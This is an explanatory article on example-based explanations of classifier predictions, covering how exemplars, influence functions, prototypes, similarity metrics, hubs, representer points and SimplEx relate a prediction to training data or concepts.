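# Explaining one prediction with several training examples or concepts

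## What does it mean to explain one prediction by several examples?

An example-based explanation accounts for a model's output by pointing to items in the model's training data. Suppose a birdwatcher gives a program a photograph, and the program returns the name "clay-coloured sparrow" along with three photographs from its training data. The birdwatcher's photograph is called the query, and the three training photographs are called exemplars. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) groups several kinds of explanation under this heading: examples similar to the query, examples that influenced training, typical examples of a class, and concepts that many examples share. These can look identical on a screen, but what the birdwatcher can conclude from the three photographs depends on how they were chosen.

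### From a photograph to a prediction

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a common dataset for classifying birds, covers 200 species and has 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its output becomes the input to the next layer. A layer's output is a vector, called the photograph's representation at that layer. We can treat this vector as a point in a representation space, which has one dimension for each entry in the vector. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel may be close together in this space.

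The last layer turns the final representation into one score per species, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three species, for example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Training sets the parameters using labelled photographs and a loss, which measures how badly the network does on one photograph. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct species. In the illustration, the loss is 0.14 if the bird belongs to the first species and 2.14 if it belongs to the second. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction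 opposite to the gradient, many times. Each photograph affects the parameters, but its effect is mixed with those of thousands of others. Once training ends, the classifier works without the photographs.

### When the examples did the predicting

Older methods kept their training examples and used them to make predictions. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set, finds the k items closest to the query and returns their most common label. Case-based reasoning extends the idea from labels to problems in general, as when a mechanic repairs an engine by recalling another with the same symptoms. In the standard cycle given by Poché and colleagues, the system retrieves similar cases, reuses their solution, revises it where it does not fit, and retains what may help later. Such a system needs no extra step to explain its answer, because it can show the retrieved cases it worked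 from.

A neural network does not retrieve cases that could explain its predictions, so researchers began to supply some from outside the network. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, traced the first true "twin systems" to 1999. In a twin system, the network makes the prediction, and a case-based system running on the same data uses feature weights from the network to find similar cases that explain it. In their example, the network predicts the price of a house, and the case-based system retrieves houses of similar size and location that sold for about as much.

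A buyer shown several houses may want a single figure. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes a simple way to get one, which is to multiply each house's price by its similarity to the house in question, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the similarities. For example, houses at 300,000, 320,000 and 400,000 with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give 323,000. This is a second estimate, made from the neighbours, and it may be very close to the network's price even though the network never averaged anything. Keane and Kenny acknowledge this limit and class twin systems as post hoc explanation, meaning that they provide a rationale after the fact.

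### Resemblance, cause and computation

Someone who presents a training example as an explanation may be claiming that the model represents the example and the query similarly, that the prediction would have been different if the model had been trained without the example, or that the model calculated its score from the example.

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the query and counts their labels to get its answer, so the examples that resemble the query are also the ones the classifier uses. It is less clear that each neighbour causes the answer. If the classifier uses three neighbours and all are clay-coloured sparrows, deleting one from the training set brings in the fourth-nearest photograph, but the answer stays the same because the two remaining sparrows are still a majority.

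For neural networks, each claim needs its own method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that retrieves the training texts whose representations are closest to that of its output. The paper describes this feature under the heading "Similarity not causation" and explicitly makes no claim about what effect training on those texts had.

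A claim that a training example caused a prediction is a claim about what would have happened in a different training run. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated, without retraining, how a prediction would change if a given example were removed from the training data. The size of that change is the example's influence. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that one must also specify which output to measure, whether to remove the example or reweight it, and how to retrain. Different choices ranked the training examples differently, even when the researchers computed every quantity exactly.

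Computing a prediction from examples requires a model built to do so. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a network that stores prototypes, each identical to the representation of a small patch of a training photograph. The network measures how closely the query matches each prototype and adds up the weighted similarity scores to get its logits. They write that the explanations are "actually used during classification". When given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network computed a similarity score of 3.954 for a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a stored Brewer's sparrow's head.

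Suppose a network of this kind classifies the birdwatcher's sparrow, which is sitting on a grass stem, and the decision is close. Someone might show the following three exemplars. The cases are invented, apart from the score in the last.

- A photograph from the same burst as eleven others, almost identical to the query. Its representation is the closest in the training set. But delete it, retrain, and the prediction hardly moves, since the other eleven photographs taught the network the same thing. And if none of its patches is a stored prototype, no part of the score comes from it.
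- A heron standing in grass. In the training data most grass happened to be behind Brewer's sparrows, and the heron weakened that association just enough. Without it the network would have called the query a Brewer's sparrow. The heron's representation is nowhere near the query's, and the network stores no patch of it.
- The Brewer's sparrow's head that scored 1.447. The network does calculate with it: the score goes into the logit for Brewer's sparrow, and through the softmax it affects the probability of every other species. Yet the match is weak. If the source photograph had been missing, another Brewer's sparrow's head would probably have taken its place and left the answer unchanged.

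There are real cases like the heron. Koh and Liang studied a classifier that told dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Some of the images that most helped it recognise one particular fish were of dogs that looked very different from that fish to the model. Koh and Liang also found that training on one handwritten 7 made a model less likely to recognise another. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a case where removing a single training example would overturn a prediction, and that example seemed only superficially similar to the query.

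Still, resemblance and cause often go together. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For pairs of training and test photographs, they compared how often networks classified the test photograph correctly with and without the training photograph in their training data. They found 1,641 pairs with a marked effect, and in most of them the two photographs looked alike. This is decent evidence that a striking likeness can be a clue to cause, but the search covered only pairs from the same class, so it could not have found effects between photographs of different classes.

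### Why one exemplar is seldom enough

Any two photographs share many properties, and a single example doesn't show which of them mattered to the model. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person may assume the model uses their colour when it actually uses their shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, found the same problem in bird photographs. When a network matches a white pelican to a stored patch of another white pelican, the reason could be the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. Another network matched a patch of a Spotted Catbird, a greenish bird, to a patch of a differently coloured bird from another species. Nauta and colleagues altered the test image one property at a time and measured how the similarity score changed.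 They found that the match depended on the dotted texture rather than the hue, the reverse of what most people would guess from the pictures.

More exemplars can rule out some readings, but only to the extent that the exemplars differ. If the second sparrow sits on a fence and the third on snow, the grass stem cannot be what the photographs have in common. But if all three sparrows have the same pale crown stripe and buff cheek, those two features are as hard to separate as they were with one sparrow.

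The other reason for showing several examples is that a prediction may have several grounds. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, so a head and a wing bar could both add to the same logit. Showing only the head would leave out part of the sum. A prediction can also depend on many training images. *Datamodels* (2022) took 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and estimated for each the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify it. The estimate was below 40 for a fifth of the test images and 250 or less for about half. These estimates mostly err on the high side, because the search may miss a smaller group. Even so, three exemplars will usually be a small selection from what supported the prediction.

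Several examples usually explain a prediction better than one, but not always. Feldman and Zhang's pairs of training and test photographs involved 1,462 different test photographs, 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of these, only one training photograph had a marked effect. For such a test photograph, one example may be the better explanation, and adding two more would weaken it.

When several training examples explain one prediction, what they show together matters as well as what each shows alone. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that the highest-ranked training examples often repeat one another, so a reader who has seen the first learns little from the second.

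### Concepts instead of examples

Unlike an exemplar, which presents all its properties at once, a concept isolates one. Poché and colleagues define a concept as an abstraction of what several samples have in common, such as trunk, branch or leaf for pictures of trees. Inside a model, a concept corresponds to a direction, region or cluster in representation space. Madsen and colleagues give an exact definition of a concept as a pair consisting of a variable that the model computes with and a description in words of what the variable stands for.

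Their model is built so that each logit splits into contributions from concepts plus a residual that belongs to no concept:

logit = (sum of the concepts' contributions) + residual

In the sparrow example, a logit of 4.0 might be the sum of 2.1 from "striped crown", 1.2 from "wing bars" and a residual of 0.7 (the numbers are invented), a breakdown that no set of photographs could show as clearly.

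Explaining a prediction by concepts requires somebody to describe each concept correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The label would mislead even though the arithmetic was correct. A photograph needs no such label, which is one reason people so often present a concept by showing examples of it. Concepts are also harder to test as causes of a prediction. One can delete a photograph from the training set and retrain the model, but a concept such as "striped crown" is not a single item in that set. To test what it contributed through training, one would have to decide which photographs count as showing it and remove or edit them all.

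### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a program that predicts reoffending and believes the program's explanation describes how it actually made its prediction. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than no explanation.

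Exemplars can look convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Three good photographs of clay-coloured sparrows make the answer "clay-coloured sparrow" look right, and they would do so equally well if they came from a field guide. Asking people whether the exemplars seem apt therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to assess faithfulness, since people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though none would show how the system reached its answer.

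The test of whether a set of exemplars is faithful depends on what they are claimed to show. If the claim is that they resemble the input, the distances must be measured in the model's own representation space. If the claim is that they caused the prediction, the test is to retrain the model without them, or to make a sound estimate of the result. If the claim is that the model uses them to compute its score, changing a stored prototype should change the score by the predicted amount. Madsen and colleagues state a general version of this last test, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. They add that the intervention must be of a kind the model was trained on, because otherwise the result may only show how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained to handle.

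Few explanations would pass such tests in every case, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected that none would. They proposed grading how faithful an explanation is for each model, task, or even individual input, but researchers have not agreed on how to assign the grades. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, so whether an explanation is judged faithful can depend on the task and the model.

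## How is closeness measured inside a model?

A program that picks exemplars needs a relevance metric, a rule that scores how strongly a training example is related to the query. Most relevance metrics compare two vectors. Two reasonable rules can pick different nearest neighbours from the same vectors, so the claim that an exemplar resembles the query "for the model" is incomplete unless the vectors and the rule are specified.

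### Distance, cosine and dot product

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

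As an illustration, take the query (2, 2) and three candidates.

| Candidate | Distance from the query | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 6 |
| (4, 4) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 16 |
| (9, 0) | 7.28 | 0.71 | 18 |

Each rule ranks a different candidate first. The first candidate is nearest, the second has the highest cosine because it points in exactly the query's direction, and the third has the largest dot product because it is long, even though it points 45 degrees away. The rankings differ only because the vectors have different lengths. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that for vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine) and the dot product equals the cosine, so all three rules rank the candidates the same way.

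The vectors usually come from the last hidden layer, because the network computes its logits from that layer's representation. Joining the representations from all layers into one long vector keeps details that the last layer has dropped. Comparing raw inputs, such as pixels, ignores the model. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so one must first reduce a text to a single vector, for instance by taking the last token's vector or averaging them all.

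### Comparing gradients

Another measure of closeness is how much an additional training step on one input would change the network's output for another. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2019) defines similarity this way. If the network processes two inputs very differently, training on one hardly changes its output for the other.

The calculation needs only two gradients of the loss, g for the query and g′ for a training example. One training step on the example changes the parameters by −ηg′, where η is a small step size, and this changes the query's loss by about −η(g · g′). A large positive dot product therefore means that training on the example would lower the query's loss. Gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The loss requires a label and the query has none, so people usually use the class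 the network predicted.

Influence functions also start from two loss gradients, but correct for the curvature of the loss. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models, including raw gradients, gradients scaled to length one, gradients adjusted the way the Adam optimiser adjusts its steps, and final-layer representations. Agreement between gradient-based and representation-based scores was low.

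### How the label gets into the metric

Gradients and representations give different neighbours because gradients also depend on the prediction error, as the final layer shows. This layer multiplies the representation h by a table of weights, with one row per class, to get the logits. The prediction error r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry. Under cross-entropy, the loss changes at the rate r_c as the logit of class c increases. That logit changes at the rate h_j, the j-th entry of the representation, as the weight in row c and column j increases. The gradient for this weight is therefore r_c × h_j, and the gradient for the whole layer is the table of all such products, the outer product of r and h.

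To get the dot product of two such tables, multiply them entry by entry and add up r_c h_j r′_c h′_j over every c and j. This sum factors into (r · r′)(h · h′). The length of each table is the length of r times the length of h, so dividing by the lengths gives:

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′)

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives this for logistic regression, which amounts to a network with only a final layer. The cosine between two examples' gradients is the cosine between their errors multiplied by the cosine between their representations. The error cosine depends on the labels. An error is never positive at its label's entry and never negative elsewhere, so two examples with the same label have errors whose signs agree everywhere, and their error cosine cannot fall below zero. If the labels differ, the signs conflict at the entries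 for those two labels, and the error cosine is often well below zero.

In the earlier three-species example, the network predicts the first species, with probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the error is (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). Suppose one training photograph shows the first species and has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another shows the second species and has probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their errors have cosines of 0.98 and −0.94 with the query's error. If their representations have cosines of 0.80 and 0.95 with the query's, the gradient cosines are 0.78 and −0.89. The second photograph is therefore closer to the query in representation space but ranks far lower by gradient cosine.

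With only two classes, the cosine of the errors is always 1 or −1. Many networks also have no negative entries in their last hidden layer, so the cosine of two representations from that layer cannot be negative. In a two-class network of this kind, the final layer's gradient cosine never ranks an example of the other class above one of the predicted class, whatever the pictures show. With more classes there are exceptions, mainly when the network wrongly gave the same third class a lot of probability for both pictures.

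The label can also affect the gradients of earlier layers, because the prediction error passes back through every layer in training. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested something close to this in language models, where the "label" is the text of the answer. They took questions from five benchmarks and put each into seven answer formats, such as true or false, or a choice of four letters. They left out the gradients of the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that shared answer words could not directly make the gradients similar. Across eight models, sets of questions with the same answer format but different tasks had a gradient cosine near 0.4, after a correction for noise. When the questions stayed the same and the format changed to a different type, the cosine was near 0.0. The exemplars shown for a multiple-choice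 answer may therefore be other multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects.

### Three tests of relevance metrics

Hanawa and colleagues set three minimum requirements for a metric that picks similar examples:

- The randomization test ranks the training examples by relevance to a query, once with the trained network and once with a network whose parameters are random. The two rankings should have little in common, since a metric that gives the same ranking for both is ignoring what the network learned.
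- The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the network predicted.
- The identical subclass test starts by merging the original classes at random into two large ones, say cats and lorries in one and frogs and aeroplanes in the other. A model trained on the merged classes then classifies a cat correctly, and the top-ranked example should be another cat and not a lorry.

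The tests used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks as the models. The class scores below are average success rates. The scores for hidden layers exclude logistic regression because it has no hidden layers.

| Relevance metric | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
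| Distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only metric that did well on all three tests. They attribute the poor scores of the dot products and influence functions to vector length. A training example with a very long vector can rank as closest even if its direction is barely related to the query's, as (9, 0) did in the illustration. On CIFAR-10, the same few images with long gradients kept coming up, whatever the query's class. Replacing the dot product inside influence functions with a cosine raised their class score from 0.372 to 0.779 and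 their subclass score from 0.309 to 0.659, so most of the shortfall came from length rather than the curvature correction.

The subclass column also shows a weakness of the last layer, where cosine similarity did only about as well as plain distance between raw inputs. Training a network only to separate two merged classes doesn't require its last layer to distinguish cats from lorries in the same merged class. Including the earlier layers in the comparison helped.

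### What the tests can and cannot establish

A metric can pass the randomization test without being faithful. For example, a metric could shuffle the training examples, using the network's parameters as the random seed. Its rankings for the trained and the random network would be unrelated, so it would pass the test, but the rankings would be worthless as explanations.

The line between passing and failing is also not sharp. Last-layer cosine passed overall, even though its scores from the trained and random networks had a rank correlation of 0.60 on one of the two tabular datasets. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that one attribution method, TRAK, gave informative scores even with randomly initialised models. Some of what makes two examples related is already present in the data and the network's design before training.

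A more serious problem with the class tests is that they can fail a metric for giving a true explanation. Hanawa and colleagues offer them as tests of plausibility, on the grounds that people would dismiss an explanation in which a picture is a cat because it resembles a dog. But a metric would fail the identical class test if it correctly ranked first one of the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish. It would also fail if it correctly ranked first the nearest representation and that belonged to another class, or if it picked an apt neighbour that had been mislabelled.

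Gradient cosine's near-perfect class score is also weak evidence because the metric uses the query's predicted label and the training examples' labels, and the formula above rewards a match. Picking a random training example from the predicted class would score 1.000. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues' logistic regression model was right only 35% of the time, but gradient cosine still had a success rate of 1.00, against 0.26 for the cosine of the raw pixels, because it found exemplars that matched the predicted class even when the prediction was wrong. If the network called a clay-coloured sparrow a Brewer's sparrow, gradient cosine would probably show the birdwatcher a Brewer's sparrow as the exemplar. Last-layer cosine might show a clay-coloured sparrow instead, which would at least give the birdwatcher a reason to doubt the prediction.

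The subclass score of 0.753 is better evidence, because the subclass cannot be inferred from the merged class labels. Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine of the errors alone did no better than chance on that test.

Other tests rank the methods differently. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) compared influence functions with a close relative of gradient cosine that uses gradients of the logits. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the gradient method scored 0.979 and 0.975 on the two class tests, while influence functions scored 0.107 and 0.096, about what random choice would give. Yolcu and colleagues then changed some training labels at random and measured how early the mislabelled examples appeared in each method's ranking. Influence functions scored 0.991 and the gradient method 0.030, where a random ranking would score 0.5. Mislabelled examples have a high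 loss, and influence functions favour high-loss examples. The gap on the class tests also depends on the model. On CIFAR-10, influence functions scored 0.835 on the identical class test, close to the 0.868 of an approximate version of the gradient method.

Even so, influence functions may not identify the cause of a prediction. Yolcu and colleagues also added a mark to some training images of one class, then looked at marked test images of other classes that the network wrongly put in that class. The mark very likely caused these errors, so a marked training image should rank first. Influence functions never ranked one first, while the gradient method did so 97.7% of the time on MNIST. The marked images may be interchangeable, like the sparrow photographs from a single burst, in which case a correct estimate of each image's influence need not rank one first. But then the most influential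 single example is a poor guide to why the network made the mistake.

### Why a cosine can be arbitrary

Cosine similarity between representations does not use labels, so it seems safer, but it has a different weakness, which Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) describe in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear recommender systems, which learn a vector, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors.

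When a model predicts scores with dot products, its predictions may not determine the cosine between two items. For example, if a user is (3, 2) and two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predicted scores are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the second entry of every user by 10 and dividing the second entry of every film by 10 changes the user to (3, 20) and the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predicted scores are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98. Rescaling the first entry instead of the second makes the cosine −0.98, again without changing the scores.

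Whether training determines the scale of the vectors depends on how it penalizes large numbers. Steck and colleagues show that if the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, every rescaling that leaves the product unchanged is an equally good solution, and one of them makes every item completely unlike every other. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. They leave open whether that solution gives the best similarities.

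Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. The same rescaling is possible at the final layer of a classifier. Doubling one entry of every representation and halving the weights that multiply it changes the cosines between representations but leaves every logit the same. Gradient cosine at that layer changes too, since the cosine of the representations is one of its factors. So two networks that give the same outputs for every possible input can differ in which training photograph is nearest to the query.

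Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine. If training holds every item vector to length one, then with enough varied items a rescaling would break that constraint, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. The problem therefore largely does not apply to models trained to compare things by cosine, such as most models that embed sentences for search. It can still apply to an ordinary classifier, which computes its logits from unnormalised dot products.

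### When a few dimensions dominate

Cosine adds up one product per dimension, so a dimension with very large values can outweigh the rest. The vectors (50, 1, −1) and (50, −1, 1) are exact opposites in their last two entries, but their cosine is 0.998. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in language models of the time, a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine between any two tokens.

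The problem persists in some newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen similarity metrics on nineteen models that turn text into vectors. In GPT-2, an early language model, a single dimension held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Nine of the models had dominant dimensions, including Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024. On these nine, the best alternative to cosine beat it by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with labels for sentence pairs. On the other ten, the average gain was 0.001. Those ten included most of the models trained to compare texts, but not E5-Mistral. One good alternative compares only the order of the entries in each vector, so a giant entry counts simply as the largest.

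Parupudi also removed the ten strongest directions from the nine affected models, and the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect on the gap between cosine and the other metrics. A closer match with the labels makes explanations more plausible. However, Parupudi cites earlier work in which removing such outlier dimensions damaged the language model BERT, which suggests that BERT was using them. A metric that discards them may therefore find neighbours that seem plausible to people but are not close for the model.

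Even without a rogue dimension, cosine gives every dimension the same weight, whether or not it matters for the question. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well embedding models capture relationships between physical measurements. Learning a separate weight for each dimension improved the rank correlation from 0.357 to 0.481 for one model, but only from 0.373 to 0.397 for another. The first model's vectors held information that plain cosine did not fully capture.

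### Points that are close to nearly everything

Some training examples are neighbours of many queries, while others are never neighbours of any. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains how these "hubs" and "antihubs" arise. In a space with many dimensions, two independent random vectors are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two such points is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. The query's own distance from the centre is fixed, so its nearest neighbours tend to be the examples closest to the centre, which are much the same for every query. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points take their place.

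Real data are less extreme, but recent image models still show the effect. Salvy and colleagues looked at the five nearest neighbours of every image in four datasets. With DINOv2, 10% to 14% of images were antihubs, meaning they were in no other image's list. With the newer DINOv3, 20% to 26% were. The 1% of images that appeared most often under DINOv3 did so 8 to 10 times as often as the average image. Scaling all vectors to length one, which amounts to using cosine, reduced the average share of antihubs from 20% to 12% across all the models and datasets tested.

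Text retrieval can be worse. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten for each. With one common way of reducing a passage to a single vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top ten. Some had to be left out, since 6,980 lists of ten have room for at most 69,800 different passages, but a search that spread its results evenly could have left out only about 30%.

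If a hub appears as an exemplar, the viewer learns little about the query, because the same photograph would have appeared for many others. Finding hubs takes little computation: count how often each training example appears across a large set of queries. Hubs are not always a fault, however. In a dataset of birds, a hub might be a very typical sparrow. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have worked on removing hubs but seldom asked whether they do harm.

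Salvy and colleagues got rid of almost all antihubs by repeatedly rescaling distances. Each rescaling divides the distance between two points by a measure of how far each lies from its own neighbours, which pushes points in crowded regions away and pulls isolated ones closer. Because the new distances are relative to each point's neighbourhood, the chosen exemplar may not be the one whose representation was closest to the query's in the original distances.

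## Can a prediction be written as a mixture of known examples?

A list of nearest neighbours shows which examples lie close to the query, but not how much each contributes or how much they leave unexplained. A mixture could show both. If a query's representation were 60% one photograph's and 40% another's, and averaging the two photographs' logits in those proportions gave the query's logit, the pair would account for the prediction numerically. This idea followed earlier work that only counted neighbours.

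### Counting neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses neighbours to check the predictions of a trained network. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose representations have the highest cosine similarity with the query's. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. A high count means the training data give that class little support.

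The method then compares this count with the counts for several hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on. The class's score is the share of those examples whose count is at least as high. For example, if 40 of 750 examples have at least as many dissenting neighbours as the query, the score is 5.3%. The method predicts the class with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility.

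Replacing the network's own answers with these hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers. Credibility was better than the softmax at flagging unfamiliar inputs. When the digit network received pictures of letters, average credibility was 6%, while the average softmax probability of the predicted digit was 33%.

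Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a mistake. A network trained on ImageNet had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and Stock and Cissé had linked this error to racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. This suggested that the ball mattered too, so Papernot and McDaniel tested the idea by cropping it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images with the new label all showed white tennis players. Because all ten original neighbours came from the predicted class, they could not have revealed support for a different label.

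Deep k-Nearest Neighbors computes its own predictions from the neighbours, but the original network does not, and counting the neighbours' labels cannot reproduce the network's logits.

### An exact sum over the training set

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that under certain conditions a logit is exactly a sum with one term for each training example. Let h be the query's representation at the last hidden layer, h_i that of training example i, and r_i the prediction error on that example. For a network trained with cross-entropy on n examples,

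logit of class c = sum over i of α_ic (h_i · h), where α_ic = −r_ic / (2λn)

The formula needs three conditions:

- The last layer computes the logits by multiplying the representation by a table of weights.
- Training adds a penalty to the average loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squares of those weights, with λ above zero.
- Training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

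The formula follows from the fact that the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at a stationary point. For the weights of class c, the penalty's gradient is 2λ times the weights, and the loss's gradient is the average of r_ic h_i over the training set. The weights must therefore equal the sum of α_ic h_i, and multiplying them by h gives the formula.

For example, if there are 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.001, then 2λn = 2. Suppose the network gives a training photograph of the second species probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the error is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). If the dot product of the photograph's representation with the query's is 10, the photograph adds 2.0 to the query's logit for the second species and subtracts 1.5 from the first's and 0.5 from the third's. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise a score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

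The inhibitory examples helped explain a recurring error. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each contained antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or elephant. Training on these images apparently made the network lower the antelope score for photographs of small antelopes beside something larger.

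Such a list can omit a training photograph even if it is identical to the query. If the network classifies that photograph with near certainty, its error is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the formula's sum. The three largest terms may also make up very little of the logit, because the sum has one term for every training example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

For the many networks that do not meet the conditions, Yeh and colleagues retrain only the last layer, with the penalty, to match the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 7 seconds, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. Explaining a query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. But the explanation is exact only for the retrained layer.

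It is also not a measure of influence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method depends only on the last layer's representations, whereas influence functions use the entire model. Removing a training example and retraining would change those representations and the errors on the other examples, but the formula holds both fixed.

### How SimplEx builds a mixture

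*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which explains a prediction with a corpus that the user chooses. The corpus doesn't have to come from the training set, so a doctor could use patients they know.

After the last hidden layer, the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so averaging two photographs' representations at that layer also averages their logits. Averaging the photographs pixel by pixel does not necessarily do this. SimplEx needs a network of this form, and it explains logits rather than probabilities because the softmax is not linear.

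**The mixture.** SimplEx looks for weights w_1 to w_C, none negative and all adding up to 1, that minimise the distance

‖h − (w_1 h_1 + … + w_C h_C)‖

where h_1 to h_C are the representations of the corpus examples. All the possible mixtures together form the corpus's convex hull. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners. If the query lies inside the hull, some mixture matches it exactly. Otherwise SimplEx finds the nearest point in the hull.

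The **residual** is the distance that remains. The error in the logits is at most the residual times the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a vector. For example, if three corpus examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and logits of 5, 4 and 1 for some class, the mixture's logit is 3.9. If the network's logit is 4.0, the error is 0.1.

A large residual can indicate that the query is unlike anything in the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 British prostate cancer patients with 100 American ones and compared them all with an American corpus. Ranking the patients by residual picked out the British ones more reliably than nearest-neighbour methods did. In a similar test with handwritten letters among digits, SimplEx did about as well as the nearest-neighbour methods. A small residual means only that the corpus covers the query's part of the representation space, so the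 prediction may still be wrong.

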